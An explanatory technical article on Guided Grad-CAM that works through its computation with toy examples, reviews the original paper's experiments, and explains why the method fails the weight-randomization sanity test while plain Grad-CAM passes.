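# Guided Grad-CAM: how it works, why it was adopted, and why it failed the weight-randomization test

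## What is Guided Grad-CAM, and how is it computed?

Guided Grad-CAM shows which parts of an image led a neural network to recognise a class of object. It takes an input image, a trained network and a class, such as "tiger cat", and returns an image of the same size in which the bright pixels should be the ones that mattered for that class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced it in *Grad-CAM* (2016), along with a simpler method, Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM image by the image from an older technique, guided backpropagation. In 2018 Adebayo and co-authors reported that the combined images barely change when random numbers replace all the network's learned weights, whereas plain Grad-CAM images do change.

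### Feature maps, class scores and gradients

Guided Grad-CAM is used on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), image models that slide small learned filters over their input in successive layers. At each position, a filter produces a number that is large when the patch underneath matches the filter's pattern. The grid of these numbers is called a feature map. Most layers then apply a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The feature maps get smaller in later layers. A filter in the last convolutional layer may respond to something like an ear or a wheel, but its feature map has so few cells that it shows only roughly where the ear or wheel is. The remaining layers turn the feature maps into one number per class, called the class score or logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

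The gradient of a class score consists of the rates at which the score would change with a small change in each pixel or each quantity inside the network. Backpropagation computes these rates by starting at the score and working back through the layers. The score is a better starting point than the class's probability, which can also rise just because the other classes' scores fall.

The plain gradient map is the unmodified gradient of the class score with respect to the image's pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to rank pixels by their influence on the score. They reasoned that although a CNN's score is a complicated function of the image, close to any one image it is approximately a weighted sum of the pixels, and the derivatives are the weights. The plain gradient map is an attribution map (or saliency map), an image that gives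 each pixel a value for its importance to a class score.

### The problem: sharp maps or class-specific maps

Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient, produces pixel-level attribution maps detailed enough to pick out whiskers and stripes, but it can fail to distinguish between two objects in the same photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues used a picture of a dog beside a cat to make one map for "boxer" and one for "tiger cat". The maps were nearly identical, with both animals highlighted in each. *Grad-CAM: Why did you say that?* (Selvaraju, Das and colleagues, 2016), a shorter companion paper, called the two maps indistinguishable. Such a map doesn't help explain why the network answered "cat".

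Heatmaps made from the last convolutional layer had the opposite problem. They were class-discriminative, meaning that they differed between classes for the same image, highlighting the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". But they were too blurry to show why the network had chosen "tiger cat" in particular. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted a single image that was both class-discriminative and detailed.

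### Class activation mapping

The class-specific half of the method goes back to class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, devised for CNNs with an unusually simple ending. In such a network each of the last feature maps shrinks to a single number, its average, and the class score is a weighted sum of those averages. Write A_k(i, j) for the value of feature map k in cell (i, j), Z for the number of cells in a map, and w_k for the learned weight that ties map k to the class. The score y is then

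```
y = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) · Σ_ij A_k(i, j)
```

Everything here is a sum, so the order can change:

```
y = (1/Z) · Σ_ij [ Σ_k w_k · A_k(i, j) ]
```

The part in square brackets has one value per cell, and that grid of values is the class activation map. The score is the map's average, so each cell's value is its exact contribution to the score. Most attribution methods can only approximate such contributions.

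CAM does not work on every architecture. Many CNNs of the time, including VGG-16, passed their feature maps through several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every cell of every map, so they had no single weight w_k for each map. Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild these networks. They cut VGGnet off after its last convolutional layer, added a new convolutional layer with 1,024 filters, then the averaging step and one layer of weights, and trained the result further on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. They reported that classification performance usually dropped by 1–2%, which roughly matches their top-5 results, where an answer is right if the true class is among the five best guesses. On the stricter top-1 measure, error rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, though adding two convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9%.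 CAM therefore explained the rebuilt and usually slightly worse network rather than the original. It could not be used at all on networks that write captions or answer questions about images.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues kept CAM's weighted sum and found another source for the weights. Choose a class and compute the gradient of its score with respect to every cell of every feature map in the last convolutional layer. Then average that gradient over each map:

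```
α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)
```

The number α_k measures how much the score would rise, per cell, if map k became a little stronger. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, followed by a ReLU:

```
L = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A_k )
```

L has the same grid size as the feature maps, which is 14 by 14 cells for VGG-16. Computing it requires no retraining or changes to the network. y can be any output with a gradient, including a word in a caption.

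Where CAM applies, Grad-CAM gives the same heatmap up to a constant factor, except that it adds a ReLU. The derivative of CAM's expression for y with respect to any cell of map k is w_k/Z, where Z is the number of cells. Since α_k is the average of these derivatives over the map, it also equals w_k/Z. Z is the same for all maps, so it disappears when the software rescales the heatmap for display. (The main text of the Grad-CAM paper gives α_k = w_k, and the appendix supplies the constant. Zhou and colleagues' CAM paper defines the pooling step as a sum instead of an average, so the constant does not arise under that convention.)

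The ReLU removes negative cells so that the heatmap shows only evidence in favour of the class. The Grad-CAM paper interprets these cells as probably belonging to other objects in the picture. It tested the ReLU's effect on ImageNet's validation images by drawing a box around the brightest region of each heatmap and counting how often the predicted class or the box was wrong. The error was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. Heatmaps from earlier layers located the object progressively worse.

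Outside CAM's special architecture, averaging the gradient throws information away. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, pointed out that each feature map enters the sum with a single weight, so its pattern of high and low cells goes through intact or upside down, whatever the gradient was in the individual cells. Suppose the gradient over a four-cell map is 6, −2, −2, −2. The average is zero and the map drops out of the heatmap, even if its only active cell is the one with the 6. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies gradient and feature map cell by cell before adding up. For CNNs that end in one fully connected layer they proved that it highlights just the locations that raise the score. Grad-CAM has no such guarantee of being faithful, that is, of reflecting what the network computed whether or not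 the map looks sensible to a person. (VGG-16 ends in three fully connected layers, so HiResCAM's guarantee does not cover it either.)

This way of computing Grad-CAM is still in use. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes the same averaged gradients and extends them to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, by arranging the patch values of the last block back into a grid. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers on CAM-style methods and found that most differ in how they set the weights, which layer they use and how they test the result. They list coarse maps and saturation as weaknesses of Grad-CAM itself. Saturation occurs when a feature matters but the gradient is close to zero because the score has levelled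 off.

### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the high-resolution component of Guided Grad-CAM in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). They had built a CNN without the usual pooling layers and wanted to see which image patterns its higher units responded to. Zeiler and Fergus's existing deconvolution method, or "deconvnet", sends a unit's activation backwards through the network to the image, but it failed to produce recognisable structure for the new network's higher layers.

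Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution and the plain gradient treat convolutional and pooling layers the same way and differ only at the ReLUs. Guided backpropagation, introduced later, also changes only the ReLU step.

Consider what the ordinary gradient does there. If a ReLU's input was negative on the way up, its output was zero, and a small change in the input would have left it at zero. The derivative is zero, so nothing passes back. If the input was positive, the gradient passes unchanged, whatever its sign. The deconvolution method ignores the input from the forward pass and blocks a signal if the signal itself is negative. Guided backpropagation applies both tests, and a signal gets through only if the forward input and the arriving gradient are both positive. For four units in one layer:

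| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU, forward pass | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Gradient arriving from above | 4 | 5 | −3 | −1 |
| Plain gradient passes back | 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Deconvolution passes back | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes back | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 3 was active, and its activity lowered the score. Its plain gradient is −3, which guided backpropagation sets to zero. Springenberg and colleagues chose to remove negative gradients because they belong to neurons that lower the activation they wanted to visualise, and the pictures came out much cleaner without them. Unit 2 shows how guided backpropagation differs from deconvolution, which passes back a 5 even though the unit was inactive for this image.

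Guided backpropagation makes this cut at every ReLU between the score and the pixels, so the effects accumulate and the result is no longer the derivative of the score. The paper that introduced the method acknowledges in a caption that deconvolution and guided backpropagation "do not compute a true gradient but rather an imputed version".

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tried applying the rule only to the ReLUs in the convolutional layers, and also to every ReLU in the network. According to the code documentation of Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, the override does not work properly if a network calls its ReLUs as functions instead of as separate modules.

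### Multiplying the two maps

Guided Grad-CAM then enlarges the Grad-CAM heatmap to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which sets each new pixel to a distance-weighted average of the nearest cells. Finally, it multiplies the enlarged heatmap by the guided-backpropagation map, pixel by pixel.

A toy case shows the whole calculation. Take an image of 4 by 4 pixels with a cat in the upper left and a dog in the lower right, and a network whose last convolutional layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. Map A1 responds mostly to the cat and map A2 mostly to the dog:

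```
A1 =  4  1        A2 =  0  1
      1  0              1  4
```

Suppose the gradient of the "cat" score with respect to these cells is

```
for A1:  10   2        for A2:  -3  -5
          4   0                 -2  -6
```

The averages are α1 = 4 and α2 = −4. The weighted sum 4·A1 − 4·A2, and the heatmap after the ReLU, are

```
sum:  16    0        heatmap:  16   0
       0  -16                   0   0
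```

Bilinear interpolation spreads the heatmap over the sixteen pixels. Beside it stands an invented guided-backpropagation map, with detail on both animals:

```
enlarged heatmap         guided backpropagation
16  12   4   0            5   2   0   0
12   9   3   0            1   3   0   0
 4   3   1   0            0   0   4   1
 0   0   0   0            0   0   2   6
```

(Real guided-backpropagation maps also contain negative values, because the signal still has to pass through the first layer's filters after the last cut.) Their product is the Guided Grad-CAM map for "cat". For "dog", let the averages be α1 = −4 and α2 = 4, and keep the guided-backpropagation map as it is, since in practice it hardly differs between classes. The heatmap then sits in the opposite corner:

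```
product for "cat"        product for "dog"
80  24   0   0            0   0   0   0
12  27   0   0            0   3   0   0
 0   0   4   0            0   0  36  12
 0   0   0   0            0   0  24  96
```

Each animal has almost disappeared from the other's map. The 4 in the "cat" product is a dog pixel, left over because interpolation spreads the heatmap beyond the cell it came from. Captum uses nearest-neighbour enlargement by default, which copies each cell into a solid block. With that setting, the cat's four pixels become 80, 32, 16 and 48, and the dog disappears entirely from the cat's map. Two programs' versions of Guided Grad-CAM can therefore draw visibly different pictures from the same network.

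The "cat" and "dog" products differ only in their heatmaps, because both use the same guided-backpropagation map. That map supplies the fine detail. In VGG-16, with its usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, each heatmap cell corresponds to a patch 16 pixels wide. The heatmap changes only gradually across such a patch, so any stripes or whiskers visible inside the patch were already in the guided-backpropagation map, and Grad-CAM only made them brighter or dimmer.

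Selvaraju and colleagues also tried deconvolution in place of guided backpropagation. The results were similar, but they saw artifacts with deconvolution and found guided backpropagation generally less noisy, so they kept guided backpropagation because of how its images looked. They also tried replacing the true gradient with the guided one when calculating Grad-CAM's α. Localisation error fell slightly, from 59.65% to 59.14%, but the heatmaps became worse at telling classes apart. With the deconvolution rule, the error rose to 83.95%. They therefore kept the true gradient in the heatmap. A Guided Grad-CAM image thus combines two backward passes through the same network, using the true gradient to locate the highlighted region and the altered gradient to show the detail within it.

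## Why was it adopted, and what did the original experiments show?

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with crowd workers, one on whether people could tell which class a map was for and one on whether the maps helped them pick the better of two networks. They also compared the maps with the effect of covering up parts of the image, and with boxes drawn by a captioning system. Their results for Guided Grad-CAM and its two ingredients were:

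| | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who named the right class | 44.44% | – | 61.23% |
| Preference for the better network (−2 to 2) | 1.00 | – | 1.27 |
| Rank correlation with covering up patches | 0.168 | 0.254 | 0.261 |
| Brightness inside a caption's box, relative to outside | 2.32 | 3.27 | 6.38 |

Neither human study included plain Grad-CAM, so neither tested whether the fine detail helped people more than a blurry heatmap would have.

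### Naming the class

For the first study, Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs with exactly two labelled kinds of object from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard image collection, and used VGG-16 and AlexNet to make maps for each kind. Forty-three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, viewed the maps and answered the question "Which of the two object categories is depicted in the image?" The study used 90 image-category pairs, with four types of map for each pair and nine ratings per map.

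With guided backpropagation, the workers did worse than if they had guessed between two options. If both objects show up in both maps, a worker can only guess. Multiplying the maps by the Grad-CAM heatmap raised the workers' score by almost 17 points, but they still got nearly two in five answers wrong.

The other two types of map used deconvolution, alone and multiplied by the Grad-CAM heatmap. The published scores for the combined map differ. The 2017 conference paper and an early preprint both report that the heatmap raised deconvolution's score from 53.33% to 61.23%, which would exactly tie with Guided Grad-CAM, yet both call Guided Grad-CAM the best method. The journal version gives 60.37%, which fits that ranking. Each method received 810 answers (90 pairs with nine ratings each), so Guided Grad-CAM's lead in the journal version is about seven answers. A lead that small is no reason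 to prefer guided backpropagation to deconvolution as the source of detail. Guided backpropagation alone scored lower than deconvolution alone, despite its more attractive images.

The study is decent evidence that Guided Grad-CAM is at least somewhat class-discriminative, but not that the network relied on the details in the picture. A worker can answer correctly whenever the outline of the horse is visible and its rider's isn't, and anyone could make a picture like that without a network by cutting the horse out of the photo by hand.

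### Picking the better network

In the second study, 54 workers saw one map from AlexNet and one from VGG-16 for the same image, and rated which network seemed more reliable. The scale ran from −2 to 2, where 1 meant VGG-16 was "slightly" more reliable and 2 meant it was "clearly" more reliable. VGG-16 was the better network, with a mean average precision (a score for how well a network ranks images containing an object above those without it) of 79.09 against 69.20. Selvaraju and colleagues used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so the workers couldn't judge the networks by their answers. They also varied which network came first.

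The workers preferred VGG-16 with both methods, slightly more strongly with Guided Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the maps can help users place trust in a network that generalises better.

I don't think the design supports that much. It compares only two networks, which differ in architecture as well as in what they learned. VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers with small filters, while AlexNet has five and starts with filters eleven pixels wide. Backward signals through such different layers could produce different-looking images whatever the weights were, and the workers may just have liked the look of VGG-16's. A cleaner comparison would have used two copies of one architecture, one trained well and one badly. Guided backpropagation already scored 1.00 without the heatmap, which adds to my doubt.

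### Covering up patches

Only the occlusion comparison checked the maps against the network's behaviour. Occlusion masks one patch of the image at a time and records how much the class score changes. It is slow, but it measures the effect of each patch directly. Selvaraju and colleagues computed the rank correlation between occlusion maps and attribution maps on 2,510 PASCAL images. A correlation of 1 would mean that both maps ranked the image's parts in the same order of importance, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated.

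Guided Grad-CAM correlated best with occlusion maps, at 0.261, compared with 0.220 for c-MWP and 0.208 for CAM, two rival heatmap methods. That correlation is still weak, and plain Grad-CAM reached 0.254, so multiplying in the fine detail added only 0.007.

The tiny gain doesn't prove that the detail is wrong, because an occlusion map can't resolve anything much smaller than its patch, such as whiskers. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that masking part of a tissue slide creates artifacts that distort the resulting map. So the experiment modestly supports the heatmap but leaves the stripes and whiskers largely untested.

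### The caption boxes

Guided Grad-CAM has its largest lead over Grad-CAM in the last row of the table. For this test, Selvaraju and colleagues used DenseCap, a system that proposes boxes around regions of a picture and writes a caption for each. They took five of its captions per image and made maps for them with a different captioning network, which had never been trained on boxes. They scored each map by dividing its average brightness inside the box by its average brightness outside, so a uniform map scores 1.

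Multiplying the two maps would by itself produce a jump of roughly this size, from 3.27 to 6.38. If both maps are brighter inside the box but are otherwise unrelated, the ratio for their product is the product of their ratios, 3.27 × 2.32, or about 7.6. The measured 6.38 (± 0.99) is a bit lower. Guided backpropagation can get its ratio of 2.32 just by highlighting the edges of objects, provided that the boxes contain more edges than the background does.

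Selvaraju and colleagues did not replace the trained weights with random ones in any of these experiments. A good heatmap multiplied by a drawing of the object's edges could have done well in all of them.

### Explaining VGG-16's mistakes

Selvaraju and colleagues also applied Guided Grad-CAM to ImageNet photographs that VGG-16 had misclassified. For each photograph, they made one map for the correct class and one for the class the network had chosen. They published four examples, including two in which the correct class was not among the network's top five guesses. They found that some errors came from ambiguities in the ImageNet task, and concluded that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations".

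A heatmap shows only that the network responded to one corner of the photograph. Guided Grad-CAM is appealing because it shows a recognisable shape in that corner, which a person can then match to the wrong label. But there are only four pictures, and the explanations were judged by whether they seemed reasonable to a person. Selvaraju and colleagues did not report covering the highlighted shapes to see whether the wrong answers went away.

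Their study of a "doctor" versus "nurse" classifier, which used plain Grad-CAM, went further by testing a prediction based on the heatmaps. The heatmaps suggested that the network relied on faces and hairstyles, and in the training images 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%, as predicted. The paper reports no comparable result for Guided Grad-CAM.

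### Why it spread

Guided Grad-CAM was convenient because it took little compute and, unlike CAM, needed no retraining. The heatmap requires one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and the guided map adds a full backward pass to the pixels. Occlusion, by contrast, requires a new forward pass for every patch.

The method also worked beyond classification. In one persuasive example, Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about pictures, and asked for the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow top. The maps highlighted the lower part for the answer "red", the top for "yellow", and the whole hydrant for "yellow and red".

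Ready-made code also contributed to the adoption of Guided Grad-CAM. Captum's *Guided GradCAM* documentation has a working example of a few lines, in which the user supplies a network, a layer, an image and a class number. It contains a technical warning about ReLUs but nothing about the randomization test. Captum also offers two measures for judging explanations, infidelity and sensitivity, but both alter the input rather than the weights.

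Other libraries build on existing code. SoftwareMill's FoXAI, another explanation toolkit, imports Captum's version. The *Gradcam guided* page of AUCMEDI, a medical-imaging library, credits an implementation dated July 2020, although Adebayo and co-authors had reported the method's failure in 2018. A developer who follows these pages gets the method without learning about that failure.

### Grad-CAM is the popular one

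One paper introduced both Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, so its citations don't show how many people use the guided version. Recent work suggests that people mostly use plain Grad-CAM. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) goes straight from plain gradient maps to Grad-CAM. *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models* (2025) applies Grad-CAM to brain scans and averages the heatmaps over groups of participants. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) uses it on eight retinal scans, all from patients with the same disease. Innani and colleagues, who surveyed more than 100 pathology studies, give a Grad-CAM heatmap as a typical example of an explanation.

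Papers sometimes name Guided Grad-CAM but present plain Grad-CAM. *A Novel CustNetGC Boosted Model with Spectral Features for Parkinson's Disease Prediction* (Karthik, Pandiyaraju and colleagues, 2025) describes Guided Grad-CAM as a high-resolution, class-discriminative technique, but its formulas and pseudocode are for the plain Grad-CAM heatmap. Someone searching for the guided method by name would count this paper by mistake.

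Awareness of the failed test seems to depend on the kind of paper, and applied researchers may never come across the result, though a handful of examples can't settle that. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), which is about attribution methods, calls guided backpropagation's maps "edge-like" and cites the 2018 finding that attractive maps can fail to reflect a network's parameters. Innani and colleagues list randomisation among six categories of test for explanations.

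### A recent case: ranking the leads of an electrocardiogram

Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*, used Guided Grad-CAM to reach their main finding about the network. People with Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome have an extra electrical connection between the upper and lower chambers of the heart, which doctors need to locate before they can destroy it. The researchers trained CNNs to identify which of 24 regions contains the connection, using 8,842 simulated electrocardiograms from a virtual model of one healthy person's heart. The network they chose to explain, which treats the twelve leads (the recorded signals) as columns of an image, was right 95.03% of the time.

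They then asked which leads mattered most. For every correctly classified test recording, they computed a Guided Grad-CAM map and summed the absolute values for each lead. Lead V2 ranked highest, followed by aVF, V1 and aVL.

Plain Grad-CAM could hardly have produced this ranking. The network has three layers of 9-by-9 filters, so every cell of the last feature maps draws on all twelve leads, and the researchers found that the heatmaps spread across several leads at once. The ranking therefore depends largely on guided backpropagation, which is more selective but is also the half of the method most in doubt.

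Ragonesi and colleagues don't mention the randomization test in their text or their 70 references. They acknowledge that no formal framework exists for validating such maps on physiological signals, and that V2's prominence may partly reflect the anatomy and electrode positions of their single subject. To support the ranking, they cite an earlier study of the same simulated data, in which V2 was the lead whose shape varied most with the location of the extra connection. But that finding concerns the signals, so a map that traced the sharp features of a recording, whatever the network had learned, might also put V2 first. Recomputing the ranking with random weights would have tested this possibility with little extra work.

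## Why did it fail the weight-randomization test when Grad-CAM passed?

Guided Grad-CAM failed because of its guided-backpropagation half. That half discards negative signals, which makes it reproduce parts of the photograph more or less regardless of what the network's upper layers have learned. Multiplying the result by Grad-CAM's blurry heatmap leaves most of that detail unchanged. Grad-CAM itself uses the true gradient, which depends on those upper layers, so its heatmaps change when the weights are randomized.

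### The test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map explaining what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. They made maps from a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers, and made the maps again. If the two sets look alike, the method can't help with a task such as debugging the network. Passing the test proves much less, since a useless map could change too.

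Their main network was Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet. They randomized its weights in 17 stages, working from the output to the input and adding one more block of layers at each stage, until no learned weights remained. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the others trained, to see which layers each map depended on. They repeated the tests on smaller networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes), including networks with no convolutional layers.

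They compared maps using Spearman rank correlation, once with the signs of the maps' values and once without. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and a correlation of local edge directions. All four measures were within 0.002 of zero when they compared plain gradient maps with pure noise, so a high score reflects some similarity between the maps.

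Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM heatmaps both changed when the researchers randomized the network's weights. When the gradient maps kept their positive and negative signs, their rank correlation with the originals fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, according to the paper, "show no change regardless of model degradation", and randomizing single layers also left their maps almost unchanged. When the researchers applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, they called the maps from the trained network and from a completely random one "virtually indistinguishable".

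### The correction

The "no change" result turned out to be wrong. When Sixt, Granz and Landgraf repeated the experiment for *When Explanations Lie* (2020), they got different guided-backpropagation maps and confirmed a bug in the original code. The bug had kept the maps for both guided methods identical when the randomization reached the early layers, those nearest the image. In the code repository for *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo has since withdrawn the claim of complete invariance. According to the correction, the weights of the higher layers still don't affect guided backpropagation, but randomizing the lower ones distorts the map. Even then, the map from a completely random network looks a lot like the input image.

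This makes the X-ray example doubtful, because a completely random network also has random lower layers. But a narrower version of the main finding still holds. The upper layers turn general visual features into a decision between classes, so a map that doesn't depend on them can't explain why the network classified an image as "cat" rather than "dog".

### Shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a data randomization test. They shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion MNIST training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained networks until the networks got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. A network can only do this by memorizing, and on new images these networks did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

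Plain gradient maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM heatmaps broke up into more disconnected pieces. Guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly too, but for a handwritten 0 they still gave positive importance to most of the digit. This is a milder failure than the one under weight randomization. The maps did respond to the shuffling, and the complaint is that a person looking at one would still find it plausible. (Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of tasks confounds the paper's results.)

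### How clearly did Grad-CAM pass?

Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the measure. Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation had similar SSIM scores, the highest of the methods, meaning that their maps stayed the most similar to the originals. By SSIM alone, Grad-CAM would have failed alongside the two guided methods. The conclusion that Grad-CAM is sensitive to the weights must be based on the other measures and on how its heatmaps look.

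SSIM probably gives Grad-CAM too high a similarity score. Adebayo and colleagues used a window 5 pixels wide, and the SSIM formula contains small constants that push the score towards 1 where both windows are nearly flat. Inception v3's last feature maps are 8 by 8 cells. Grad-CAM stretches its heatmap from that size to cover an image 299 pixels wide, so each cell is about 37 pixels wide and the heatmap barely varies within a window. Much of a guided map is close to zero, which could raise its score in the same way.

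Grad-CAM should respond to randomization, at least of the top layer. Inception v3 has the simple ending that CAM requires, so Grad-CAM's α values come straight from the last layer's weights, and the first of the 17 stages replaces every α with a random number. The feature maps are still the trained ones, however. If many of them are strongest on the bird in the picture, a random mixture may still highlight the bird.

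### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks the places where brightness changes sharply. It uses no network and no training, so its output doesn't explain a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues compared edge-detector images with attribution maps for three photographs and found that the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled the edge images most. When they blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges, the guided-backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much the same.

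"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" argues that convolution makes the maps resemble the output of an edge detector. Its example is a network with a single 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the neighbouring positions where the filter fired. Across a patch of plain sky, the same neighbouring positions fire around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At the edge of a roof, the pattern of firing changes and the gradient changes with it, so the edge shows up even if the filter is random.

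This can't be the whole cause, though. The plain gradient map also looks like an edge detector's output in the one-filter network, yet the plain gradient passed the test in Inception v3. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only in how it handles negative signals at the ReLUs, so that handling must be part of the cause.

### How random filters redraw the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) worked out the effect of that difference in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They began with a small network with one convolutional layer of random filters, a ReLU, and one layer of random weights that produces the class scores.

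Take one patch of the image and treat it as a list of numbers, y. A filter w fires if its weighted sum with the patch, w·y, is positive. On the way back, every filter that fired adds a copy of itself to the map, multiplied by the weight v that connects it to the class score:

```
map at this patch = sum of v · w, over the filters that fired
```

Every filter that fires points partly in the direction of the patch, y. In the directions perpendicular to y, the filters are as likely to point one way as the other, so those components cancel when many filters are averaged. The average therefore points in the direction of y.

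The v's determine whether this average reaches the map. Random weights are negative as often as positive. The plain gradient keeps the signs, so it subtracts about half the filters from the other half, and the result is noise. Guided backpropagation sets the negative v's to zero, so all the remaining filters add up, and their sum looks like the patch.

A toy patch of two pixels, y = (1, 0), shows the effect. Filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) both fire on it. Suppose the network has two copies of each, with different weights:

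| Filter w | Weight v | Plain gradient adds | Guided backpropagation adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| (1, −1) | 2 | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |
| (1, 1) | −2 | (−2, −2) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | −3 | (−3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| **Sum** | | **(0, 2)** | **(5, 1)** |

The patch was bright on the left and dark on the right. Guided backpropagation returns (5, 1), which is also brighter on the left, while the plain gradient returns (0, 2), which is unrelated to the patch.

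For random weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c, Nie and colleagues calculated the average contribution per filter:

```
guided backpropagation:   c²/(2π) · y/‖y‖
plain gradient:           0
```

Here ‖y‖ is the length of y, a measure of the patch's overall strength. Neither the class nor any particular weight appears in the guided result. Overlapping patches each redraw their own piece, and together they redraw the image. (Dividing by ‖y‖ evens out strong and weak patches, so the match is only exact if all patches have about the same strength.)

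Deconvolution, an older method, also drops negative signals, but it includes filters that did not fire, and its average in this small network is zero as well. Adding a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest response in each small window, mostly restricts the backward signal to filters that fired. Deconvolution then redraws the image too, as it did in a VGG-16 with random weights.

The cancelling works because CNN filters are small. A filter covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 numbers, and on the order of a thousand filters are enough to redraw the patch accurately. In a network where every hidden unit takes the entire image as input, there are far more directions to cancel. Nie and colleagues tested such a network with 70,000 hidden units on an image shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and its guided map was still worse than one from a CNN with 64 filters.

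### What training changes

The calculation applies to random weights. In a trained network, the filters no longer point in all directions, so some patches activate hardly any of them. First-layer filters mostly respond to edges, which removes smooth areas from the map, and later layers remove more. Guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of a photograph of a tabby cat in the random VGG-16, but only part of the photograph in the trained one, where some of the background was missing.

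The map therefore contains some information about which patches get through the trained network's convolutional layers, so the label "edge detector" is slightly unfair. Nie and colleagues compared guided maps with a simple edge detector that subtracts from each pixel its left-hand neighbour. The detector highlighted every horizontal change in brightness, including background that the guided maps left out.

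They then loaded VGG-16's trained weights only up to a chosen layer and left everything above it random. As they added trained convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the map. Once the trained weights reached the last block of convolutional layers, the map hardly changed whether the three dense (fully connected) layers above were trained or random, even though the network's predictions are worthless when those layers are random.

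Randomizing the weights in only the first convolutional layer made the guided map blurry. This fits the later correction to the 2018 test and contradicts the original report that randomizing a single layer made almost no difference.

Nie and colleagues argue that the dense layers have so little effect because sending a guided signal back from any unit in VGG-16's first dense layer gives nearly the same picture. They base this on two randomly chosen units in that layer, whose incoming weights had nearly the same bell-shaped distribution. Each class score sends back a mixture of these pictures with no negative amounts, so the maps for different classes also look nearly the same. Two units out of 4,096 are weak evidence about the whole layer, but the prediction that the map barely depends on the class held up on a large sample. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Nie and colleagues picked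 two classes at random, made a map for each, and measured the distance between the maps. The average distance was much smaller for guided backpropagation than for the plain gradient, in both the trained and the random VGG-16.

An adversarial image gave the same result. The researchers altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, but the guided map stayed almost the same even though the label had changed.

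### Later evidence on the discarded signals

In 2020, Sixt and colleagues repeated the weight randomization on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another widely used CNN, with 200 ImageNet images and a range of methods that alter the backward pass. Guided backpropagation's maps stayed identical when they randomized VGG-16's last layer. They also replaced the signal at an upper layer with two unrelated random signals, sent each one back towards the image, and compared the results at each location. For nearly all the methods, the two signals ended up almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means exactly the same direction), so the signal from the upper layers made little difference by that point.

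Sixt and colleagues proved that this must happen for several of these methods, because each step back multiplies the signal by a table of numbers with no negative entries. The proof does not cover guided backpropagation, which keeps the negative weights and removes negative signals instead. They describe its failure as a different kind and cite the 2018 analysis of random filters to explain it. They do conclude that negative values are crucial for avoiding the problem described in their proof.

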